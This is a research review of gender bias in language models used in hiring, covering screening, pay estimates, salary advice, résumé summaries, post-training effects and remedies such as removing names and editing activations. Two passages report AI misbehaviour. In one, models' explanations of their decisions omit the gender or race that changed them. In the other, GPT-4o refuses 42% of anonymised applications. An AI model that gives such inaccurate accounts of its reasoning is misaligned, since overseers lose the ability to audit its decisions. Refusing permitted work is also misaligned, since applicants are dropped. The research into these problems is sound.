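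Studies disagree even when they look at the same kind of occupation, so opposite biases cancelling out across occupations can't be the whole explanation for their different results. Rozado found that models preferred women in nearly all of 70 professions, including many that men dominate. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher both in jobs with a small share of women and in jobs with a large share. Wilson and Caliskan found that embedding models favored men in 14 of 27 tests, which cancellation can't explain because each test covered a single occupation.

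Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave all six models the same advertisements, so a different mix of occupations can't explain why one model chose women 1.4% of the time and another 87.3%. It also can't explain why, in the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men and most later models favoured women on the same set of postings.

A model's gender gap in an occupation can be thought of as an overall preference for men or women, which is the same for every job, plus an occupational pattern, which favours whichever gender is more common in the job. In the Bocconi study, the overall preference was about zero, so the gap ran from 2.7% in men's favour to 2.7% in women's favour. If a model had the same occupational pattern but also added 3% to every woman's score, women would be ahead in every occupation, by 0.3% in the most male-dominated ones and 5.7% in the most female-dominated ones.

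In the study by Cruz and colleagues, GPT-4o's preference for women among Mexican CVs was clearest for primary school teachers, much weaker for software developers, and not measurable for truck drivers. Rozado's results may show a similar pattern, since the only profession without a significant preference for women was carpentry, where very few women work. However, one profession out of 70 is weak evidence.

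*Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 73,500 prompts about occupations to test RoBERTa, an older language model, and models from the GPT and Llama families. All the models showed human-like gender stereotypes, but their preferences differed, and GPT-4o-mini favoured women. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training meant to align models with human values may be too weak to remove the stereotypes and may add new biases in the opposite direction.

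The occupational pattern therefore explains some of the disagreement, mainly between studies that chose different jobs. The rest comes from the overall preference for one gender, which varies with the model and probably with the task. Rozado's models chose between a man and a woman directly, while the Bocconi models scored applicants, and a direct choice can magnify a small preference for women until it outweighs the occupational pattern. Most of the Bocconi models are also newer than Rozado's, so we can't tell from these two studies alone whether the task or the generation of models matters more.

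## Gender differences in pay estimates, job suggestions and written descriptions

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models: When ChatGPT Becomes a Hiring Manager* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that most of the models it tested favored women in hiring decisions but suggested lower pay for them.

### Women hired more often but paid less

Gerszberg and colleagues took 120 résumés, five from each of 24 fields, and asked each model in separate requests how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, whether it would hire them if places were limited, and what total annual pay it would offer. They signaled gender with a common first name in one version of the test and with a set of pronouns after a gender-neutral name, such as Jordan or Casey, in the other.

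On average, the models hired women 14.46% more often than men with identical résumés. This is a relative difference, so a model that hired 50 out of 100 men would hire about 57 out of 100 women. The models also tended to rate women as more qualified. But with first names and the basic prompt, the difference in hiring was statistically significant for only two of six models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B.

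Every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay than men. At the largest gap, a woman was offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man, but this result came from one model (Mistral 7B), one field (consulting, with five résumés) and one version of the prompt. Across all fields, the gap was less than three cents on the dollar.

The models answered each question without seeing their other answers, so the lower pay wasn't a response to having hired more women. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question carries an obvious risk of bias. A request for a salary may look more like a factual question, and the pay figures in a model's training text reflect what men and women earn. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

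The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. One asked the model to give a reason for its answer, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons made the models hire 15% fewer applicants in the test with first names and 26% fewer in the test with pronouns. The fairness statement increased bias in at least one case. GPT-3.5's hiring rates didn't differ significantly between pronouns under the basic prompt, but differed overwhelmingly with the statement added.

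Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias as one minus the p-value, which makes it hard to tell how close the prompts came to working. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With thousands of answers, gaps of five and ten percentage points can both have p-values below 0.001. Both would then count as a bias of more than 0.999, and a prompt that halved the gap would seem to have had no effect.

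### Pay estimates for 2,484 résumés

Keita and colleagues used the same public collection of résumés on a much larger scale. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and models from DeepSeek, Meta (Llama) and Mistral read every version both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert trained in fairness. In separate requests, each model estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

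The men's versions had the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average (about $760 to $2,700 a year), close to the 1.6% in the Bocconi study. It appeared in all six groups and remained under 48 different ways of analysing the data. For a single résumé, though, either version could get the higher salary.

When the researchers supplied the whole profile but asked for a salary based only on the name, the gender gap in salary grew in eight of the ten combinations. This instruction may itself encourage a model to rely on the name, so it is more of a stress test than a realistic request.

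Describing the recruiter in the prompt as fairness-trained didn't help much either. When the models considered the entire profile, this description significantly changed the gender pay gap only for GPT-3.5, narrowing it by $321. It had a larger effect on the average pay estimate for men and women combined, which changed by 3.6% to 9.4% in four of the five models. How an employer describes the recruiter may therefore affect an applicant's estimated salary more than the applicant's gender does.

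### How much of the pay gap comes from the name

Keita and colleagues ran another experiment on 300 of the résumés with White and Black names to measure the effect of a woman's name apart from the gendered wording. They separated the identity header (the line with the name, honorific and pronouns) from the descriptors (an opening adjective, a leadership phrase and a sentence about how colleagues see the applicant). They then combined each header with each set of descriptors.

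Let *S* be the average salary, with one letter for the header and one for the descriptors. *S*(MF), for example, is the salary for a man's header with the descriptors written for women. The two effects are

header effect = ½ × {[*S*(MM) − *S*(FM)] + [*S*(MF) − *S*(FF)]}

descriptor effect = ½ × {[*S*(MM) − *S*(MF)] + [*S*(FM) − *S*(FF)]}

They add up to *S*(MM) − *S*(FF), the full gap between the original versions. Suppose a model estimates $82,000 for the original male version, $80,000 for the original female version, $81,200 for the man's header with the women's descriptors, and $80,800 for the woman's header with the men's descriptors. The header then accounts for $1,200 of the $2,000 gap and the descriptors for $800.

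The table shows the results as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions. Positive numbers favour men. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it.

| Model | Role | Header | Descriptors | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | Recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
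| Mistral | Recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19 (not significant) | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | 0.45 (not significant) | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama | Senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | 0.47 (not significant) | 2.85 | 3.32 |

The descriptors written for men raised the salary in all eight cases, but a man's header did so in only four. In those four, the header accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptors seem to account for the whole gap. These shares are approximate because the experiment used only 300 résumés.

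Some of the descriptor effect may not be bias, since a phrase such as "board committee chair" can count as a qualification. But the effect would still disadvantage women if people, or the models that help them write, used such phrases mostly for men. In that case, hiding candidates' names would leave much of the gap in place.

Both studies used old models. Gerszberg and colleagues used models from 2023 and early 2024, because their paper grew out of a 2024 master's thesis. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026 but used GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

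### Salary advice for applicants

More recent models also suggest higher pay for men, at least when they advise applicants. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) analysed 86,000 answers to requests for help negotiating a job offer. They began with 6,000 open-ended requests that stated the applicant's gender. The applicants were marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants, aged 35 or 45. On average, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men.

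The other 80,000 requests came from a preregistered experiment. They indicated gender only through first names and pronouns, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a target salary. All four recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama) to $15,915 (Claude). The average gap was $5,820, but it falls to about $2,500 when Claude is excluded.

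None of these four models favoured men overall in the screening tests by Gao and colleagues and by Hoffstedde and colleagues, and three favoured women in at least one of those tests. The difference between hiring and pay results therefore doesn't seem to be confined to old models. But the screening and salary tests used different applicants and prompts, and advising an applicant differs from setting pay for an employer. Testing the same models on both questions with the same résumés would show whether the difference holds.

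The models also advised men and women to negotiate for different things. Born and colleagues had the models rank 25 terms of employment by importance. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as high for women as for men, and the odds for parental leave were 2.26 times as high. For company shares or stock options, the odds were about 1.6 times as high for men as for women. The prompts did not mention the applicants' families or preferences.

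These priorities closely matched traditional gender roles. The researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a family's breadwinner or its caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to prioritise it for women (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.71).

One objection is that the models may just be predicting what men and women want, since women may value flexibility more on average. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They also cite evidence that the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrinks when people are reminded of the long-term cost in pay. The objection has some force for parental leave but less for salary targets, because few applicants of either gender would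 want to ask for less money, all else being equal.

An applicant can't easily notice gender bias in salary advice, because each answer looks reasonable and the applicant doesn't see what an identical applicant of the other gender would have been told. Born and colleagues didn't test whether people follow the advice, so its effect on pay is unknown. Salary advice may also be an unusually sensitive test for bias. Keita and colleagues cite a study that found far more bias in such advice than in answers to benchmark questions.

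### Job suggestions and ideal candidates

The evidence is weaker that models steer men and women with the same background towards different jobs. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest a job for each of 24 fictitious Italian graduates, half of them women, and repeated each request three times. The model suggested human-resources jobs five times for women and once for men, and operations or technical jobs three times for women and six times for men. Neither the job titles nor the industries differed significantly by gender. With only 72 answers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

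The descriptions differed more clearly. GPT-5 gave three adjectives per answer, 108 for each gender. For women, 27 were about relationships and emotions, such as "empathetic" and "supportive", compared with 11 for men. Words about leadership and influence, such as "persuasive", appeared 25 times for men and 13 times for women. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the evidence is weaker than that value suggests because the test treated every adjective as independent, even though nine described each graduate and three came from the same answer.

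In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (2026), the same researchers then reversed the task by giving 114 real Italian job advertisements to GPT-5 and asking it to describe and draw the ideal candidate for each. The model made 81 of the candidates men and 33 women. Every ideal candidate for a human-resources role was a woman, and every one for an operations, technical or manufacturing role was a man. In the portraits, 26 of the 33 women were smiling, compared with 22 of the 81 men.

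These results look much more extreme than those for job suggestions, partly because the prompt forced the model to choose "Female" or "Male", which magnifies slight associations. Ullasci and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its training data, but showing this would require comparing its choices with that data or with the people who hold these jobs in Italy. Recruiters also rarely need to know an ideal candidate's gender. The result matters more if an employer uses such a profile or portrait to advertise the job or to judge applicants.

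Keita and colleagues found only a small difference in a much larger test of job suggestions. The first job a model suggested was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men than for women, which might reflect the leadership phrases in the men's versions of the résumés. The lists for men and women shared few titles, but this is weak evidence of a gender difference, because in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two lists for the same version of a résumé overlapped no more than a man's list and a woman's did.

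### The careers ChatGPT invents for women

A model that writes a résumé from little information has to make up career details, and gender can influence them. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write résumés for men and women and then rate them. ChatGPT wrote more than 34,500 résumés across 54 occupations, according to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*. The women in these résumés had less experience and were 1.6 years younger on average, according to Nature Asia, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women.

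ChatGPT gave its highest ratings to older men. A low rating may be fair when a résumé shows less experience, but ChatGPT had generated the résumés itself and given women less experience. A paired-résumé test of the rating step alone would miss this. Applicants who supply their own dates and jobs should largely avoid this problem, consistent with the Bocconi finding that detailed information makes generated résumés less stereotyped.

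Guilbeault and colleagues found the same age pattern outside ChatGPT, with women appearing younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, most of all in well-paid, high-status occupations. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. This is evidence that distorted portrayals can influence people who hire, although the participants saw pictures rather than résumés written by a model.

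Letters of recommendation, for which the model gets more guidance, may differ less by gender. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* compared letters for applicants for orthopaedic surgery training. Length and broad measures of language didn't differ significantly by gender. A few kinds of words, including words about helping others, differed slightly, but it is unclear whether this would matter to anyone reading the applications.

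### How wording can affect a later decision

In some hiring systems, one model summarises an application, and a recruiter or another model decides from the summary. A stereotyped summary could lower an applicant's chances even if the recruiter or second model never learns the applicant's gender.

A model can repeat gendered wording from the application or add it because of the applicant's name. In the recommendations Keita and colleagues collected, women received more adjectives about warmth and men received more about assertiveness. Most of this difference arose because the models repeated descriptors already in the profiles. When the researchers kept the descriptors the same and changed only the header, only one of 16 comparisons showed a significant difference, and it went against the stereotype.

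*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million summaries that four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote of fictitious résumés. The fictitious applicants had names associated with men and women in four racial or ethnic groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The prompt required neutral wording such as "they", so the summaries almost never revealed a name or gender.

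The facts and overall tone barely changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but occasionally changed a lot. For one applicant for a chief executive job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" under a Black man's. A program that measures how active and self-directed a description sounds scored the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90. Many recruiters would probably see a smaller difference.

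To find out whether the wording mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score applicants from 1 to 10. The scoring models saw the original résumé, the whole summary or only its fourth sentence. If *k* of an applicant's eight versions reach the score needed to advance, the share of pairs of versions with different outcomes is

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28

If six of the eight versions advance, for example, the outcome differs in 12 of the 28 possible pairs, or 43%. With a pass mark of 6, this share averaged 8.8% across all applicants for one scoring model and 10.2% for the other when they were given only the fourth sentence, which contained the evaluation. It averaged 5.6% and 2.9% with the original résumé, and 4.4% for both models with the whole summary. Decisions were therefore less stable when the models were given only the evaluation, and about as stable with the whole summary as with the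 résumé.

This instability didn't consistently favour any group. Some groups scored systematically higher than others when the scoring models read the original résumés, but these differences almost disappeared when the models read only the fourth sentence. An applicant's result can still depend on how the summarising model happened to phrase its opinion, and an audit of average scores would miss this.

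Much of this variation was random. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in wording, repeating the request with the same name did too. An employer could therefore find many of these cases without knowing anyone's gender by generating each summary twice, then have a person review the applications whose two summaries were very different.

Only models did the scoring in this experiment, but some evidence suggests that recruiters also respond to gendered wording. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. The more assertive wording that raised the models' salary estimates might therefore reduce a woman's chances with a human recruiter.

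## Causes inside the model and attempts to remove the bias

Researchers have two main explanations for gender bias in language models' hiring decisions. One is that models learn the labour market's stereotypes from their pretraining text. The other is that post-training meant to counter these stereotypes overcorrects, making models favour women. Comparisons of the same models before and after post-training support parts of both explanations. Removing names from applications works if nothing else in them reveals gender, while instructing models to be fair is unreliable. Editing a model's internal activity reduces the bias, but many employers lack the access this requires.

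### What the two explanations predict

If stereotypes absorbed from training text were the whole cause, a model would favour candidates of whichever gender is more common in the job. This bias would already appear before post-training, and in every kind of output, including salaries and invented careers. Newer models would differ from older ones only as much as their training text differed.

If overcorrection were the whole cause, the preference for women would appear only after post-training, mostly in recent models, and would extend to male-dominated jobs. It would also be strongest when a request looks like a test for discrimination. A question about whom to hire looks like such a test, but a request for a salary estimate may not.

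Neither absorbed stereotypes nor overcorrection explains all the findings. The occupational pattern in the Bocconi study and the lower pay that models suggest for women look like absorbed stereotypes. The preference for women in nearly all of the 70 professions Rozado tested looks more like overcorrection. Gao and colleagues reported a reversal between model generations, but this is weaker evidence for overcorrection than it seems, because other studies found that models from 2023 already favoured women.

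Pretraining could produce the occupational pattern, and post-training could then add a preference for women in every job. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after post-training.

### The same models before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, compared ten matched pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. They used US labour-market data to create fictitious candidates for 177 occupations, and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status on the résumé. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic mattered:

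log(*P*₁ / *P*₂) = *β* × (*F*₁ − *F*₂) + *γ* × (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) + …

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the model picks the first or the second candidate. *F* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *Q* is a qualification such as years of education. The dots stand for the other qualifications, race, disability and the order of the candidates. If a man and a woman are equal in everything else, the model picks the woman with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*β*).

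Before post-training, *β* was about 0.026, so the models would pick the woman 50.6% of the time. Afterwards it was about 0.126, so they would pick her 53.2% of the time. Wang, Shen and Thaler correctly describe this as a 396% increase in the female advantage, but the woman's chance of being picked rose by only about two and a half percentage points.

Post-training therefore increased the preference for women in these models. It is less clear that attempts to correct bias were the reason, because post-training also raised the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random. If the weight on gender had grown at the same average rate as the weights on qualifications, it would have reached about 0.10. Roughly three quarters of the increase could therefore come from the models becoming more responsive to résumé content in general. Being a woman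 was equivalent to 3.3 months of work experience before post-training and 3.8 months after it.

The results for disability also suggest this. Post-training made the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large, which is hard to explain as overcorrection. Wang, Shen and Thaler point instead to Olmo 3's post-training data, in which the safety examples advocate equality for disabled people less often than for women or Black people. This might explain why the groups fared differently, but the evidence covers only three groups and one family of models. If post-training had taught equal treatment, it should have lowered the weight on gender while raising the weights on qualifications, but it didn't do this.

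The occupational results are the best evidence that both explanations hold. Before post-training, women's advantage grew with the share of women in the occupation. The estimates imply that a model would pick an equally qualified woman 49.9% of the time in the most male-dominated occupation and 51.3% in the most female-dominated one. After post-training, the figures were 52.7% and 53.6%. Post-training added a preference for women across occupations, while any change in the occupational pattern was not statistically significant. It also made women's advantage larger in better-paid occupations, an effect that absorbed stereotypes wouldn't predict.

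This comparison has two weaknesses. The résumés stated gender, race and disability together in a separate block, which may have made them unusually prominent. Comparing models before and after post-training also can't isolate the effect of the part meant to reduce bias, because post-training has many purposes.

### Tracing the change through the stages of training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested a small Olmo 3 model after each stage of post-training. The model's developers first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers asked the model for short stories about workers in 15 occupations and did not specify the worker's gender.

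After the first stage of post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times as high as before post-training. They were 2.77 times as high after the second stage and 3.14 times as high after the third. If 40% of the workers in an occupation were women at the start, the third-stage increase would raise the share to about 68%. The estimates for the three stages overlap, so only the initial increase is clear. The stereotypes also remained, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women.

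The example answers used in the first stage don't explain the jump. Words referring to women were only 7.7% more common in them than words referring to men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Even before post-training, the model portrayed workers as women more often than US employment figures would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers checked. Some of the tilt towards women may therefore start in pretraining, which neither explanation predicts in its simple form. These findings also concern how often the model writes about women in a job, which is different from whether it prefers a woman who applies for one.

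A study by Thaler and colleagues (2026), as described by Gadhia and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that stereotypes come from text. It traced associations between gender and occupation from a collection of pretraining text into an earlier Olmo model. The model exaggerated the bias in the text. Training it to follow instructions made its portrayal of men and women more balanced but preserved the stereotypes.

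The Japanese study by Hoffstedde and colleagues fits overcorrection better. Models favoured women about as much for finance manager and doctor as for nurse. They also scored women 0.14 points out of ten higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women hold few managerial positions in Japan, so it seems unlikely that a model learned this from descriptions of Japanese workplaces. But the researchers tested only finished products, so they couldn't show that post-training was the cause.

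### Removing names

Hoffstedde and colleagues also compared two remedies that employers can use without access to a model's internal workings. The models assessed each finance résumé for finance manager and secretary jobs, and each healthcare résumé for doctor and nurse jobs. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to ignore gender, and again with the names removed, for a total of 43,200 requests.

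The researchers removed the names with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that replaces personal details with placeholders. It caught every name, and the gap in women's favour fell from 0.14 points to practically zero. This was inevitable, because the man's and woman's applications were identical except for the name. The models still gave different scores to the two identical texts in 17% of pairs, which shows how much of the variation in such tests is noise.

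Removing names is less effective when other details reveal gender. The Bocconi researchers' program could usually predict gender from anonymised résumés, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages introduced bias even without names. An employer can also remove pronouns and the names of women's colleges, but removing every clue would remove much of the applicant's experience.

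GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the applications that contained the placeholder, so the researchers left that model out of this part of the analysis. An employer who automated the process without checking for refusals could lose many applicants. An ordinary label such as an applicant number might avoid the refusals, though the study didn't try one.

### Telling the model to be fair

The researchers in the Japanese study told models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap barely changed, falling from 0.16 points to 0.14. Given the uncertainty, the instruction could have reduced it by at most about 0.07 points, less than half the original gap. The researchers tried only one wording, but other instructions haven't been reliable either. The Bocconi researchers found that asking for neutrality did almost nothing. Llama 2 13B was up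 to three times as likely to hire women as men with one of Gerszberg and colleagues' fairness prompts.

Some early studies had more encouraging results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether those results would hold under more realistic conditions. They used 111 real information technology résumés, with names and pronouns indicating a Black or White man or woman. They also wrote or borrowed four fairness instructions, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity.

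With a simple prompt, most of the models showed little bias. The researchers then added the name of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details added, the same fairness instructions no longer worked. Averaged over the four instructions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, and the clear gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

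The gender gaps were usually smaller than the racial ones, but some were very large under individual instructions. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash advanced 49.6% of women and 35.6% of men. Its prompt included Meta's details, the demand for selectivity and the longest fairness statement, which warned against favouring one demographic group. In another test, GPT-4o advanced 28 of 222 women's applications and 14 of 222 men's.

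Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was responsible, but removing it made little difference. The added details may have had an effect partly because they made models more selective. Mistral Small advanced 87% of applicants with the simple prompt but only 40% with Meta's details. A preference for women rarely changes a decision when a model advances nearly everyone, so the simple tests may have been too lenient to reveal a bias that the fairness instructions never removed. GPT-4o's results suggest that there was some bias even in the simple tests. It favoured women by an average of 3.8 points with the simple prompt and 6.1 with Meta's details.

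### Asking for reasons

Asking a model to explain its decision might make it focus on qualifications, and might also reveal when gender played a part.

Asking for an explanation before the answer has an inconsistent effect on the decision. In prompts that included details about Meta, GPT-4o's gap fell from 6.1 points to 3.8 when Karvonen and Marks asked for a short explanation first. The gap rose to 7.8 when they also told the model to be highly selective.

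The explanations also did not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. In one example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" for her strong technical foundation and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

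In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. They used another language model to list details that might affect a decision and to produce versions of each application with and without them. They flagged a detail if it shifted decisions significantly and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

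Five of the seven models in the hiring test, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed hidden gender effects. All five favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. These results aren't fully independent of Karvonen and Marks's, because both studies used the same collection of résumés. But they give employers another reason not to rely on a model's explanations to check for bias. Comparing its decisions on paired applications is much more informative.

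### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop gender from influencing the decision inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. If activations for text about men and text about women differ in a consistent way, that difference gives a direction for gender, which researchers can neutralise in four steps:

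1. They gave the model short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, some about men and some about women. For each layer, they calculated the average activation for men, *m*, and for women, *f*.
2. They subtracted *f* from *m*, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scaled the whole list to a length of one. This gave the gender direction, *u*.
3. They found the midpoint between the two averages along that direction: *b* = ½ × (*m* · *u* + *f* · *u*).
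4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation *v* to the midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*.

If the average for men is 3 along the gender direction and the average for women is 1, the midpoint is 2. A token at 2.9 in Ryan's résumé moves down to 2, the same token at 1.2 in Emily's moves up to 2, and the rest of each activation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this in every layer and neutralised a direction for race at the same time. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero left some models unable to give a valid answer.

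The table shows the gender gap in interview rates for the four edited models, averaged over the four fairness instructions. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2, favouring women | 0.3, favouring women | 0.5, favouring men | −0.5 |
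| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9, favouring women | 2.6, favouring women | 0.7, favouring women | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2, favouring women | 2.0, favouring women | 1.1, favouring women | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.3, favouring men | 6.8, favouring women | 2.4, favouring women | −0.1 |

The edit removed about two thirds of Mistral Small's gap and a little under half of Gemma 3 27B's. Gaps below one point are probably noise in a test with only 111 résumés. But with one of the fairness instructions, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit. A likely reason is that a single direction in each layer doesn't capture everything the model represents about gender.

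The edit reduced general ability slightly in three of the models and more noticeably in Gemma 3 12B. That model also became less selective, advancing 67% of applicants instead of 53.5% in the test with Meta's details. An employer would have to adjust for this, since the edit changes how many people get an interview as well as which people get one.

Unlike removing names, the edit can also work on indirect clues. It reduced the racial gap even when the only hint of an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks didn't run the same test for gender.

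A model's internal signals can differ between demographic groups without leading to unequal decisions. In a hiring test described in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), signals that affected hiring differed between groups, but hiring rates didn't differ significantly. Examining these signals can therefore suggest where bias might arise, but employers still need to measure the model's decisions.

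Employers can edit a model only if they can run it themselves or its provider offers the option. Those who use GPT, Claude or Gemini through an ordinary subscription can't. For them, removing names and other obvious gender cues is the most promising of these remedies, as long as they check for refusals and test the complete system. A fairness instruction is easy to add, but there is little reason to expect it to solve the problem.

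### Stereotypes that models form from experience

These remedies target associations that a model already has when it starts screening. A system that remembers earlier hires could also form new associations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They adapted an experiment that Bai and colleagues (2025) had run with human participants. The applicants come from four invented groups, so the simulation shows how stereotypes can form but doesn't measure gender bias.

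Each model filled 40 vacancies one at a time, choosing among one applicant from each group. After each choice, it was told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the models weren't told this. If a member of one group, the Tufas, did well as a doctor, the models tended to keep choosing Tufas for similar jobs, so they rarely received evidence that applicants from the other groups were just as good.

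The researchers measured how much the groups were separated by job on a scale from 0, where each group is spread evenly over four types of job, to 2, where each group does only one type. Fair random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 choices never come out perfectly even. Human participants scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors. The jobs each group ended up in varied between runs, so the models were mostly learning from chance successes and failures rather than associations with the invented names.

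Asking the models to reason first had little effect, as did raising the temperature for most of them. Telling them to aim for diversity as well as successful hires worked best. This was an easy test of that instruction because the groups were equally good by design, so spreading the jobs among them did not reduce successful hires. Choosing between men and women would be a harder test, since a model would start with associations from its training, which the results of earlier hires could weaken or reinforce.

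## Audits of hiring systems in use, human reviewers and the law

Most of the tests described so far examine a language model by itself, but an employer usually buys screening software from a vendor, combines it with other filters, and has a recruiter look at some of the results. Outsiders can rarely run paired résumés through such a system, so audits mostly compare how many real men and women pass the screening. The largest independent study of this kind found racial disparities in many jobs but gender disparities in very few. The software it examined was not a language model, and no comparable study of a language model exists.

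### From a model to a hiring system

Testing one employer's hiring system may reveal little about another's, even if both use the same vendor, because the two systems may be quite different. Workday, an American software company, is defending a lawsuit over three features of its recruiting software. One compares résumés with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the position, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them.

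Most systems also have several filters in a row. A form may reject applicants without a licence, software may rank the rest, and a recruiter may then read the top 50 applications. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are women's chances of passing each filter divided by men's, the ratio for the whole process is

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃

If women pass each of three filters at 90% of the rate for men, *R* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the whole process looks very unequal even though no single filter does. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, for example when a ratio of 0.8 at one filter is followed by a ratio of 1.25 at the next. This wouldn't necessarily protect an employer in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory step in the process.

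A recruiter may follow or overrule the software's recommendation, so the gender gap in recommendations may differ from the gap in who gets an interview.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

The usual measure for real applicants is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign under the four-fifths guideline, but the guideline doesn't define discrimination. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may be able to show that its selection method is relevant to the job, and one with a higher ratio can still lose in court.

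Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count a job as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is also statistically significant. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the selection rates of the most-selected group and the other group, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate for both groups together. The test statistic is

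*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

and a value of at least 1.96 counts as significant.

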